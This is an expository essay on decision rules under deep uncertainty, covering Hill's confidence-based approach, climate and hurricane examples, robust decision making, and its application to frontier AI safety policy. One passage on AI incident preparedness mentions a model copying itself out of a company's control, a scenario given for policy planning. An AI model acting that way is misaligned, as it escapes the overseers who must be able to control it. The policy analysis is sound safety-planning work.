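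The test treats the benefits as known, but they may be uncertain too. If the targeted programme would produce between 60 and 150 units against a real threat, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 50% down to 20%. A best guess of 40% is then not enough to decide whether to choose that programme, and the funder may learn more by studying the programme than by studying the threat.

Extra options also require more precision. Suppose a third grant would produce 60 units if the threat is real and 20 if it is not. It would be the best choice if the probability that the threat is real were between 25 and 33%. The evaluation team would be better below that range, and the targeted programme above it. The funder would now have to place the probability in one of three ranges, one of them only eight percentage points wide.

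### Letting the stakes set the standard

The funder's moderate-confidence range of 20 to 60% includes the break-even probability, so the test does not settle the choice. Under standard decision theory, the funder would use the best guess of 40% and choose the targeted programme. The decision theorist Brian Hill thinks that whether to rely on a best guess should depend on the stakes.

In *Confidence and decision* (2013), Hill imagines a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory near maize fields. Fumes would damage the crop if the wind carried them there. Experts disagree somewhat about how likely this is, but the governor takes a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 as representative of their views and approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same site. Its pollen is as likely to reach the ordinary maize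 as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor now hesitates to rely on the estimate.

Hill puts numbers on a simplified version. The smaller project gains $10,000 or loses $1 million, and the larger one gains $10 million or loses $1 billion. Both break even when the probability of the loss is just under 1%. The governor is certain that this probability is no higher than 1%, and the advisers put it at no more than 1 in 100,000. If the governor trusts the advisers on the smaller project, that project is worth at least $9,989.90 on average. If the governor relies only on what is certain for the larger project, that project could lose $100,000 on average, so the governor rejects it. Someone who maximises expected value and cares equally about every dollar must approve both projects or neither.

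Hill's approach makes the governor's reasoning systematic in four steps.

1. Rank sets of probabilities by confidence. The sets are nested, so each one contains all the narrower ones, and wider sets earn more confidence.
2. Judge the stakes of the decision.
3. Decide how much confidence those stakes require, and take the set that matches. Hill calls the rule linking stakes to confidence a "cautiousness coefficient". It expresses the decision-maker's attitude to acting on shaky beliefs.
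4. Apply a decision rule to that set.

Data sometimes supply the nested sets directly. In one of Hill's examples, the estimated probability that a reactor component fails under extreme conditions is 0.02 to 0.05% at the 95% confidence level, and 0.005 to 0.065% at the 99% level. An engineer might use the 95% interval when choosing technology for a smelting plant but insist on the 99.9% interval for a nuclear plant. For a new threat from AI, the sets have to come from judgement, and the grades from the previous step help decide how wide to make them.

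Some philosophers reject the idea that decisions should depend on how confident we are in our probabilities. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, quotes John Broome's advice to stick with expected value even without firm probabilities, and to do one's best with the probabilities one has. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) replies by comparing two patients who each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all support that figure, while the other's contradict each other and the doctor is only guessing. Under expected value theory, both should get the same treatment, but Hill finds it reasonable for the doctor to be more careful with the second patient. Defenders of Broome's view can answer that, by the doctor's own best estimate, being more careful will leave some patients worse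 off.

### The two grants under the worst-case rule

Of the decision rules, Hill analyses the worst-case rule most fully. It means choosing the option whose lowest expected value, over the chosen set of probabilities, is highest. The targeted programme's lowest value comes from the bottom of each range.

| Confidence required | Probabilities used | Targeted programme, lowest expected value | Evaluation team | Choice |
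|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 40 | 30 | Targeted programme |
| Moderate | 20 to 60% | 20 | 30 | Evaluation team |
| High | 5 to 80% | 5 | 30 | Evaluation team |

The funder would make the same choice whether the stakes call for moderate or high confidence, so it only needs to decide whether its best guess alone is good enough. The top of each range doesn't affect the choice, so the funder can skip most of the work of building the sets and ask only how confident it is that the probability is at least 30%.

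The distinction between moderate and high confidence would matter if the evaluation team were worth 15 units. The targeted programme would then be the better choice at moderate confidence, where it is worth 20 units, but not at high confidence, where it is worth 5.

By the funder's own best guess, choosing the evaluation team out of caution gives up 10 units on average. Hill's approach lets a funder who thinks this loss is worthwhile act consistently from one decision to the next, but it doesn't show that it is.

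### Climate sensitivity at two levels of confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already reports findings in a form that suits this approach. It gives many of its claims a probability, and often a level of confidence in that probability, based on the evidence and on how much experts agree. Hill uses its 2021 statements on equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The best estimate is 3°C. The other statements follow.

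| Climate sensitivity | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2.5 and 4°C | "Likely" (at least 66%) | High |
| Above 1.5°C | "Virtually certain" (at least 99%) | High |
| Below 5°C | "Very likely" (at least 90%) | Medium |

The panel had only medium confidence in the upper limit largely because not all lines of evidence supported the same one.

These statements define two nested sets of probability distributions. The high-confidence set contains every distribution that satisfies the high-confidence statements, and the medium-confidence set contains only those that also satisfy the medium-confidence statement. The two sets differ a lot on the danger of extreme warming. The chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 5°C is at most 10% at medium confidence, but could be as much as 34% at high confidence, because the statement about 2.5 to 4°C leaves up to 34% outside that range, all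 of which could lie above 5°C.

Suppose a coastal city should build a higher sea wall if that chance is above 20%. A planner who requires only medium confidence can rule out a chance that high, but one who requires high confidence can't, and would build the wall under the worst-case rule.

*Climate change assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill 2017) examines how climate reports could guide decisions. In its toy example, scientists sort possible probability distributions into tiers of plausibility, and each wider set adds the next most plausible tier. Hill recommends that the panel report the same quantity at several levels of confidence and involve policymakers in choosing the levels. Otherwise a planner facing a high-stakes decision may find that the only published figure has medium confidence.

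### Pricing hurricane insurance

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg developed their version of the approach while working with scientists at a large insurance company, which had to price hurricane cover using models whose predictions differ. Risk Management Solutions, a leading modelling firm, uses 13 models to predict how often hurricanes will strike the Atlantic coast of the United States. Some are based on past landfalls, while others predict storms across the ocean and then estimate what share will reach land. The models also differ in how they explain the quiet 1970s and 1980s. Some assume the lull was one phase of a natural cycle and could return. Others assume it happened because particles in the air, mainly from volcanoes, cooled the sea, and these models therefore forecast more landfalls in future.

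The firm combines its models in a weighted average. Roussos and colleagues object that an average hides how much the models disagree, and that there is too little data to support the weights. The standard database has about 300 storms, only a third of them major. British regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to fail at most once in 200 years, but there are at most 120 years of usable records. Underwriters who distrust the average sometimes multiply it by a safety factor, which managers choose with no clear method.

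To compare the alternatives, the researchers made up results for ten models and priced a contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The insurer must set aside $100,000 in capital at a cost of 5%, or $5,000, so the minimum price is $5,000 plus the expected payout.

The insurer builds the nested sets by starting with the best-scoring model, which gives a hurricane a probability of 0.70%, and adding the others in order of their scores. At first it plans to count sets of up to four models as low confidence, five to seven as medium and eight to ten as high. But the modellers doubt the eighth model because its makers built it for another region, so the insurer starts high confidence at nine models instead. That way, no decision depends on adding the doubtful model. Within each level, the insurer uses the narrowest set.

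This contract would be the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it. The insurer rates the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9. The set of probabilities held with medium confidence runs from 0.68% to 0.76%. Higher probabilities are worse for an insurer, so the worst-case rule uses 0.76%. The table also shows the prices that the same model results imply at low and high confidence.

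| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Double the weighted average | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The medium-confidence price is 0.7% above the average-based price and more than 10% below the price with the safety factor. The gaps widen if the insurer sells 20 contracts and shares the capital cost among them. The prices become $970 using the average, $1,010 at medium confidence and $1,690 with the safety factor. This assumes the capital for one contract is enough for all 20, which would be unsafe if a single storm could trigger them all.

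The safety factor looks wasteful in this comparison, but the researchers chose the model results. Doubling the average gives a probability well above that of any of the ten models, the highest of which is 0.92%. This is excessive if the models cover every serious possibility, but it might not be if they share a mistake. Moving the boundary for the doubtful model raised the high-confidence price from $5,860 to $5,910 and left the medium-confidence price unchanged, so at least that judgement made little difference here.

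The approach has the advantage of separating questions that a safety factor combines. Scientists can debate which models belong in which set, and managers can debate how cautious the company should be. The approach also allows for mistakes that all the models share. Roussos and colleagues suggest that when people have reason to distrust all the models, even the widest range of results deserves only low confidence. A high-stakes decision would then need a range wider than any the models produce. The IPCC has done something similar by describing the range that contains the middle 90% of model results as only "likely", to allow for what the models leave out. The same advice applies to AI forecasts that all rely on similar assumptions.

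### When confidence falls short

The worst-case rule always produces an answer, even when the beliefs behind it have very little support. Hill has another version, in which the decision-maker prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the set. If one option has the higher expected value at some probabilities and the lower at others, the decision-maker has no preference between them. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

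At low confidence, the targeted programme is better under this rule, as it is under the worst-case rule. At moderate confidence, the rule doesn't rank the two options, because the range includes both 50%, where the targeted programme is better, and 25%, where the evaluation team is better. The evaluation team is better under this rule only if the whole range lies below 30%. The rule therefore amounts to the break-even test applied to a range whose width depends on the stakes.

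A funder who can wait may take the lack of a preference as a reason to defer the decision and look for better evidence. Having no preference is more informative than following the worst-case rule, because a funder who picks the evaluation team under that rule may forget that the choice was a response to ignorance. But if the money has to go out this month, the funder needs some other way to choose.

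In this version, lowering the stakes can create a preference but never remove one. A funder who is confident enough to choose between two large grants is also confident enough to choose between smaller versions of the same grants. But preferences need not be fully transitive. Someone may prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C, if that last comparison has higher stakes and so requires more confidence.

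### What Hill's approach gives up

Decision theorists often judge a rule by its axioms, the conditions that a person's choices must satisfy to be consistent with the rule. Hill weakens the axiom of independence from stakes the most. Suppose you can accept a certain loss of $250 or take a gamble that loses $1,000 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Then suppose every amount is divided by 20, making the certain loss $12.50 and the possible loss $50. In both cases, the gamble's expected loss equals the certain loss if the event has a 25% probability. For someone who cares equally about every dollar, expected value theory requires the same choice both times, and so does the worst-case rule with one fixed set of probabilities.

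Hill keeps half of this requirement. If you take the large gamble, you should take the small one too, but if you refuse the large gamble, you may still take the small one. The other main axioms are familiar from standard theories, although some apply only to options with equal stakes. Hill proves that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if they had a ranking of nested sets and a rule linking stakes to confidence, and followed the worst-case rule.

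Hill proves that people without precise probabilities can avoid a guaranteed loss, even if they buy and sell the same bet at different prices and let those prices vary with the stakes. For example, if you know only that an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black ones and 20 white ones, you might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million on black, and refuse to sell that bet for less than $800,000. A traditional argument for precise probabilities is that people without them will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. This argument doesn't apply to Hill's approach because it assumes that you would buy or sell any bet at the same price, and Hill sees no reason why you should.

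Critics also argue that people who depart from expected value theory can face problems over a series of choices, for example by making plans that they later refuse to carry out. Hill cites published replies, but also thinks this problem is worth accepting because expected value theory handles severe uncertainty so badly.

### Measuring the stakes

The approach can't guide a decision until someone specifies how high the stakes are, and reasonable measures of the stakes can give different results. Hill's main model measures them by the worst consequence an option could have. Hill doesn't insist on this measure, and also lists the best consequence, the gap between the best and the worst, and the worst consequence of any available option.

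How a funder measures the stakes can determine which grant it chooses. The worst result of the targeted programme is that it achieves nothing, which many funders would consider a routine disappointment. Judged by the worst result, the stakes are low, so the best guess is good enough and the funder chooses the targeted programme. But the gap between the programme's best and worst results is 100 units, and a funder who measures stakes by that gap might count them as high and choose the evaluation team instead. A funder should therefore settle on a measure before seeing which grant each measure favours, and use the same one for every decision.

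Someone can also lower the stakes by dividing up a decision. Twenty of the $50 gambles on the same event add up to the $1,000 gamble, but a person following Hill's approach might refuse the large gamble and accept the small ones one at a time. Similarly, a foundation could approve a large programme in 20 instalments, each based on a best guess that would not have justified approving the whole programme at once. Judging the stakes of all the instalments together would avoid this, but the axioms don't determine which decisions should be grouped.

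### Describing the same choice in another way

The funder can measure benefits in different units, or add the same amount to every outcome, without changing anything else, as long as it converts the rule linking stakes to confidence in the same way. But adding an amount to the outcomes in only one column of the table can reverse the result of the worst-case rule.

So far, the two-grant example has counted only each grant's benefits. Suppose the funder also includes the threat's harm in the outcomes, which would be 1,000 units if the threat is real and neither grant is made.

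| | Threat is real | Threat is not real | Lowest expected value, 20 to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | −970 | 30 | −570 |
| Targeted programme | −900 | 0 | −540 |

The break-even probability is still 30%, and the targeted programme is still 10 units better at the best guess of 40%. But both grants now do worst when the threat is very likely to be real, which is when the targeted programme helps most. The worst-case rule therefore selects the targeted programme, for much the same reason that people buy insurance. Any harm above 25 units reverses the choice over this range.

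Hill's model assigns values to whole outcomes, which is a reason to include the harm. Counting only benefits suits a funder who feels responsible for what its grants achieve but not for the state of the world. For a funder who includes the harm, a better measure of the stakes is the gap between what the available options would achieve. Such a funder can't sensibly use the worst consequence, because a catastrophe is possible whatever it does, so even a tiny grant would seem to require high confidence.

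The version of Hill's approach that allows incomplete preferences avoids the reversal because it compares the grants at each probability separately, and the difference between them is 100 × p − 30 under both descriptions. Anyone who uses the worst-case rule should try both descriptions and be suspicious if the answer changes.

### Comparing confidence between people

Two experts who both report "high confidence" may mean different things by it. Hill (2019) proposes a common scale in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*. It is based on an urn of 20 balls, each red or blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and exactly half of the draws are red. You would have little confidence after two draws that the chance of drawing red is at least 40%, but much more after 100. For example, an expert can report being about as sure of a claim as they would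 be of this one about the urn after 20 draws. Hill has built a web tool for collecting such reports.

Experts using the scale only have to judge which of two claims they are more confident in, which is easier than saying how much more. But the scale also requires evidence from an urn to be comparable to evidence about the claim being assessed, and Hill leaves open how far this holds. Draws from an urn are independent and all alike, whereas the evidence about a new threat from AI may consist of a few experiments, some theoretical arguments and the opinions of people who have read each other's work. Two experts could agree about the urn and still disagree about how many draws such evidence is worth, though the scale would at least make their disagreement visible.

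Hill's approach also keeps beliefs separate from caution. Suppose one official evaluates a bet using probabilities from 0 to 100%, and another uses 25 to 75%. If each reports only a single range, nobody can tell whether the second official knows more or is just bolder. The ranges chosen by Yaniv and Foster's students were ambiguous in the same way, because they were partly estimates and partly attempts to be informative. In Hill's approach, experts report the whole series of nested ranges, and the people responsible for the decision choose how much confidence to require. A funder can then ask advisers what they believe without adopting their appetite for risk.

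### Whether caution favours doing nothing

Requiring more confidence widens the set of probabilities, and a wide enough set can make almost any venture look bad. If the insurer had to allow for every probability up to 100%, its minimum price under the worst-case rule would be $105,000 for a policy that pays at most $100,000, so nobody would buy it.

Against the charge that the confidence approach is too cautious, Hill argues that a fixed set of probabilities applies the same caution to a $1 bet as to a $1 billion bet, while the confidence approach uses the widest sets only for the most important decisions. This defends the approach well for small decisions, but less well for possible catastrophes, where the stakes are highest and the evidence is often poorest. To be less cautious in such cases, a decision-maker could require less confidence, or use a rule that gives some weight to the best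 case as well as the worst.

The worst-case rule can still require action, because it selects the option with the least bad worst case, and doing nothing can have a terrible one. The cautious planner in the climate example builds the sea wall, and the cautious funder who counts the harm from the threat pays for the defence against it. The governor who rejects the modified maize does nothing, because in that case the danger comes from acting.

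The bias towards inaction is more serious when people leave the existing policy out of the comparison. When a funder has no clear preference between two grants, keeping the money in the bank is a third option, though the funder may treat it as neutral. It has its own expected value at each probability, and the funder should have to be as confident in the beliefs that support it as in those that support either grant.

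## Testing options across many futures: robust decision making

Hill's approach requires a funder to say which probabilities it finds plausible before comparing its options. In robust decision making (RDM), by contrast, analysts first use a computer to find out in which futures each option works and in which it fails, and only then ask how likely the failures are. Researchers at RAND, including Robert Lempert, developed the method around 2000. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert 2019) describes it as using computation to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

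RDM combines two older planning methods. In scenario planning, people prepare for a few detailed stories about the future, often only two or three. In assumption-based planning, they look for the assumptions that would ruin a plan if they were false. Simulations let analysts do both across thousands of futures.

### The steps, applied to the two grants

An RDM study has five steps, and analysts often repeat the middle ones.

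1. List the uncertainties, the available actions and the measures of success, and build a model that links them.
2. Run each action through many combinations of assumptions. Each combination counts as one future.
3. Find the conditions under which an action fails. This step is known as scenario discovery.
4. Redesign the action to cope with those conditions, and test it again.
5. Show the decision-makers which trade-offs remain.

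In the two-grant example, suppose the funder is unsure about the probability that the threat is real, which could be from 5% to 80%, and the benefit of the targeted programme against a real threat, which could be from 60 to 150 units. The funder wants an expected value of at least 20 units. Taking the probability in steps of five percentage points and the benefit in steps of ten units gives 16 × 10 = 160 futures.

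The evaluation team is worth 30 units in every future. The targeted programme is worth less than 20 units in 35 of them. A scenario discovery algorithm looks for a short description that covers most of these failures and few of the successes. A good description here is "the threat has a probability of 15% or less". It covers 30 futures, of which 28 are failures, so it is 93% accurate and captures 80% of all the failures. Raising the limit to 30% would capture every failure, but would also include 25 successes.

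Because the programme is weak when the threat is unlikely, the funder can redesign the grant by splitting the money. The table assumes returns are linear, so half the money buys half the benefit. The last column uses the funder's best guesses, a probability of 40% and a benefit of 100 units.

| Share for the targeted programme | Futures below 20 units | Lowest expected value | Expected value at best guess |
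|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 of 160 | 3 | 40 |
| 50% | 15 of 160 | 16.5 | 35 |
| 37% | 0 of 160 | 20 | 33.7 |
| 0% | 0 of 160 | 30 | 30 |

The funder can give the programme a share of at most about 37% and still reach 20 units in every future. Compared with funding only the evaluation team, this split gains 3.7 units at the best guess and loses 10 in the worst future. The simulation can't show whether that is a good exchange. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes Lempert and colleagues as saying that RDM "does not determine the best strategy", but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to think about.

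### Predicting first and optimising afterwards

In the more usual approach, experts settle on a forecast and analysts find the option that does best if it is right. With a probability of 40% and a benefit of 100 units, that option is the targeted programme. This approach is sensible when the forecast is reliable, and RDM researchers accept it then. According to Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it can fail in two ways when the forecast is poor. Either people can't agree on the forecast and take no action, or they agree on it and their plan fails when events turn out differently.

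RDM can get around the first problem because people who disagree about a probability can still agree about when a plan fails. A board member who thinks the threat has a 10% chance of being real and another who thinks 60% can both see that the programme falls short at 15% or less. They might then both accept the 37% split, which passes the test under either view. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using forecasts of artificial general intelligence to structure a range of scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They also suggest asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change with a different level of investment.

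A drawback of this approach is that a plan may protect against futures that are almost impossible. If the funder had good evidence that the threat's probability was close to 40%, splitting the grant in case it was 5% would waste money.

### Carbon taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures

In 2000, David Robalino and Lempert used the method to study whether governments should subsidise energy-efficient technology as well as taxing carbon. Mogensen and Thorstad use this study as their main example. The study compared a tax alone, a subsidy alone and the two combined. Its model simulated a varied population of people and firms deciding how to use energy. Their choices affected the economy and the climate, which affected their later choices.

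Robalino and Lempert fixed the well-known inputs, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide (280 parts per million). They gave the others a plausible range, such as 0 to 0.1 for the sensitivity of economic growth to energy costs. There were too many combinations to run them all, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that represented the rest. They then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the choice of policy, varied those, and held the others at their averages. They scored each policy by its regret compared with the best policy in the same future.

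The combined policy could outperform the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the new technologies became more cost-effective as their use grew or people could learn about them by adopting them, or both. Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities only after finding these conditions. They mapped which policy was better for each combination of the probability that climate change would do great damage and the probability that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. A government could use the map to choose a policy without settling on exact figures, much as the funder in the two-grant example needs to know only whether the threat's probability is above 30%.

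At the end of an RDM study of this kind, analysts search the full range of assumptions for futures in which a policy fails, since a sample of 1,611 futures can miss them. If the analysts find one, they revise the policies and start again.

### Regret and the worst case

We can also use regret to choose between options. The minimax regret rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the original two-grant example, that is the targeted programme, whose largest regret is 30 units, compared with 70 for the evaluation team.

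Splitting the money lowers the maximum regret further. With linear returns and a share x for the targeted programme, the regret is 70 × (1 − x) if the threat is real and 30 × x if it is not. These are equal when x is 0.7, which gives a regret of 21 units either way. Any other split has a larger regret in one of the two cases.

The worst-case rule still selects funding only the evaluation team, which produces 30 units whether or not the threat is real. Putting 70% into the programme would produce 79 units if the threat is real but only 9 if it is not. Both rules are meant to select a robust option, yet they lead to different choices on the same facts. A funder who asks an adviser for "the robust choice" therefore needs to say whether it worries more about achieving little or about missing a large opportunity.

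*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) explains why a plan that minimises regret can offer less protection in the worst case than one that trusts the forecast. Minimising regret is "inherently optimistic" because it gives as much weight to doing well in good scenarios as to avoiding losses in bad ones.

Regret has two advantages in the example. Adding the threat's harm of 1,000 units to the outcomes reversed the result of the worst-case rule, but it doesn't change any regret, because it lowers both grants' results by the same amount. The regret-minimising split also changes little with the range of probabilities. If the funder compares expected values, that split gives the programme 75% of the money for probabilities of 20 to 60%, and 67% for probabilities of 5 to 80%.

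The splits depend on linear returns. If the programme achieves nothing with less than 80% of the budget, giving it 70% wastes that money and leaves only 30% for everything else.

Climate researchers still use the rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared the regret of candidate policies across 100 versions of the world and chose the policy whose maximum regret was smallest. Allowing for model uncertainty in this way favoured faster emissions cuts.

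### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

RDM researchers often recommend a third standard, robust satisficing: seeking an acceptable result across as many futures as possible. Mogensen and Thorstad found that philosophers had hardly discussed it and examined whether it makes sense as a rule for choosing.

Robust satisficing is appealing because the policy that is best according to your best guess may be disastrous according to other probabilities that the evidence allows. Other rules for sets of probabilities have a related fault, because they use only the extreme views. Suppose two tax policies do equally well if markets work perfectly and equally badly if markets fail completely, but one does much better if markets work moderately well. The worst-case rule ranks them equally, and would prefer the other policy if it did even slightly better when markets fail completely. Robust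 satisficing also takes the middle cases into account.

Doing so requires some way to say that one policy succeeds in "more" futures than another, which may bring back the probabilities that RDM was supposed to avoid. Counting every future equally seems equivalent to treating every future as equally likely. The rule's origin supports this concern, since Lempert has traced it to a criterion Martin Starr proposed in 1966 that explicitly gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities.

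In the two-grant test, the targeted programme's failure rate can depend heavily on which futures the analyst chooses to test. The programme failed in 35 of 160 futures, or 22%. If the analyst had tested low probabilities more finely, at every percentage point from 5 to 15% instead of every fifth one, the programme would have failed in 114 of 240 futures, or 48%, without any new information about the threat.

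Counting probabilities instead of states of the world doesn't obviously help. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that uncertainty about which probability is correct always reduces to a single probability, the average. Someone who considers every figure from 5 to 80% equally likely to be correct is committed to 42.5%, and could have used that figure from the start.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer the reply that many philosophers who defend sets of probabilities regard the whole set as the correct response to vague evidence, and deny that any single member is the "true" probability. If so, saying that an option does well on most of the set is not a claim about how likely anything is. But Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that everyone will find this convincing, and RDM researchers undermine it by describing probabilities as "unknown", as if there were a correct figure to discover. The reply also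 doesn't work for ordinary futures, since exactly one of those will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to answer for these futures, which are the kind most RDM studies count.

An option that passes in every future avoids the problem, because nobody has to count the futures in which it passes. The 37% split reaches 20 units however finely the analyst divides the ranges. The funder still has to decide where those ranges end, which means judging which possibilities are too unlikely to consider.

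### Why settle for an acceptable result

Even if counting is legitimate, it is unclear why a funder should count the futures in which an option is acceptable rather than, as Starr proposed, those in which it is best. Herbert Simon, who introduced the word "satisficing", had in mind people who save effort by examining options one at a time and stopping at the first that is good enough. Saving effort doesn't justify robust satisficing, because an RDM analyst has already laid out all the options side by side.

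Mogensen and Thorstad look for a justification in voting theory. They treat each probability in the set as a voter. Under Starr's criterion, each voter votes for its favourite option. Under robust satisficing, each voter votes for every option it finds acceptable, as in approval voting.

Voting for a single favourite can split the vote between similar options. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a combination of a carbon tax and a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone, so the combination wins. If the ballot adds a second combination with a larger subsidy, the 60% may divide equally between the two combinations, and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, most people who accept one combination would also accept the other, so the tax would not win just because a second combination was listed. This matters a lot for policy analysis because an analyst can divide any policy into as many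 variants as they like.

The argument works only if the standard for an acceptable result is fixed. RDM studies usually call a result acceptable when its regret is small, and regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the funder must choose one whole grant, and someone proposes a third that would produce 110 units if the threat is not real and nothing if it is. The largest regrets become 80 units for the evaluation team, 110 for the targeted programme and 100 for the third grant. Minimax regret now selects the evaluation team instead of the targeted programme, even though the only change was to add a grant that the funder rejects.

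Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that leaders want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding such reversals is much more important, and add that regret is a poor way to define a catastrophe. Runaway warming that made Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it, in which case regret would not be large.

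Someone has to choose the fixed standard, and the choice can change which option looks more robust. In the two-grant example, let the threat's probability range from 5 to 80% and the programme's benefit be 100 units. If the standard is 20 units, the evaluation team meets it across the whole range and the programme meets it across 80% of the range. If the standard is 35 units, the evaluation team never meets it and the programme does across 60% of the range. RDM researchers give little guidance on where to set the standard.

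Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that they compared approval voting with only one alternative. Other voting methods might do better than both without needing a standard of acceptability, which Mogensen and Thorstad consider the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing. Their argument therefore gives a funder good reason to avoid counting first places, but doesn't show that the funder should settle for "good enough".

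### Lempert's case for the method

Lempert's recent case for RDM relies more on how prediction affects public debate than on a rule for choosing. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) warns that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) adds that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust in experts, because events are sure to surprise them. The alternative is for experts and the public to work out robust policies together, using several models and revising the policies as they learn.

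Someone can accept this case and still reject robust satisficing, because the simulations are useful whichever rule a decision-maker applies to the results. But the case is partly about what works in practice, and there is little evidence on that. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that researchers would have to test whether RDM leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the studies so far examine how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them. RDM dates from around 2000, so nobody can yet check the long-run results of policies chosen with it.

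### Preparing for failures of AI safety policies

Mengesha applies the thinking behind RDM to frontier AI safety policies, in which leading AI companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These policies concentrate on prevention. Mengesha thinks they neglect what happens when prevention fails, and calls this the coordination gap.

Even very reliable safeguards fail eventually. If they had a 1% chance of failing in each of 100 independent dangerous incidents, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Several companies, regulators and infrastructure operators might then have to act together without knowing one another's plans. Mengesha describes incidents that existing policies don't clearly cover, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables safety systems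 in a biology laboratory.

Preparation of this kind tends to get too little investment because everyone shares the benefits while a few organisations bear the costs. Uncertainty makes this worse. In climate cooperation experiments that Mengesha cites, players had to contribute enough together to avoid a disaster, and contributions collapsed when nobody knew how much was enough.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of dangerous scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations might also post bonds they would lose if they failed to act as promised. A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

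The registry would be a cheap way to discover that two organisations were each relying on the other. Mengesha acknowledges that it could also create false confidence if companies file plans they can't or won't carry out. The larger claim, that extra effort now does more good in preparedness than in prevention, is plausible but untested, since Mengesha runs no simulation. An RDM study could test it by comparing the two across many futures.

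The closest thing to such a comparison in European policy relies on people's judgement. For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators at the think tank rated more than 40 policy options for the European Union against five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that automate their own development. They kept 20 that seemed to do well in all five, including funding basic AI safety research and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. Five scenarios can't reveal a failure that depends on an unusual combination of conditions. The evaluators also rated the options one at a time, although CFG warns that they might not work if Europe adopts only some of them.

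### The nearest thing to a full study of AI policy

People have been suggesting computer simulations for some years. *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, based on a 2022 talk at an effective altruism conference, introduced policy researchers to the methods. More recently, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposed an open-source model that would let AI governance groups test their plans against tens of thousands of scenarios. Its author knew of nobody doing this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the suitability of RDM and similar techniques for frontier AI "largely untested". No published study appears to have taken a frontier AI policy through all the steps of RDM yet.

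Some recent work partly covers this approach. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2026) used a search algorithm to explore a huge number of policy combinations. They scored the combinations using ratings from members of the public, experts' cost estimates and a language model's judgement of how much harm each policy would prevent. The search could find combinations that people and the language model rated highly, but couldn't test whether those ratings were right. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) takes a purely mathematical approach and proves that an adjustable cap on how fast a technology can expand gives the best worst-case guarantee, however the company developing it learns about its effects.

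Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, comes closest to a full RDM study, although Gan doesn't describe it as one. Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among improving its AI, doing safety research and serving customers. A regulator wants to promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay under about 5% and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late. The main unknown is how productive safety research is.

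In the model, these promises conflict if safety research is too slow. Without such research, the most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research must halve the danger 5.8 times. At Gan's central estimate, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, or about 17.2 months in total. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months. The promises therefore cannot both be kept if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate (17.2 ÷ 30). Gan also constructs a plan that keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of that estimate. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its AI at the normal pace while still devoting most of its computing power to safety. At 69% productivity, the plan reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers get nothing for 30 months.

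Gan then tests several rules on ten versions of the technology, which differ in how safety research works.

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pause development and move the freed computing power to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 |
| Guarantee minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| Use only older models for AI research | Between a fall of 36 and a rise of 12 |
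| Cap the monthly danger | Between a fall of 74 and a rise of 24 |

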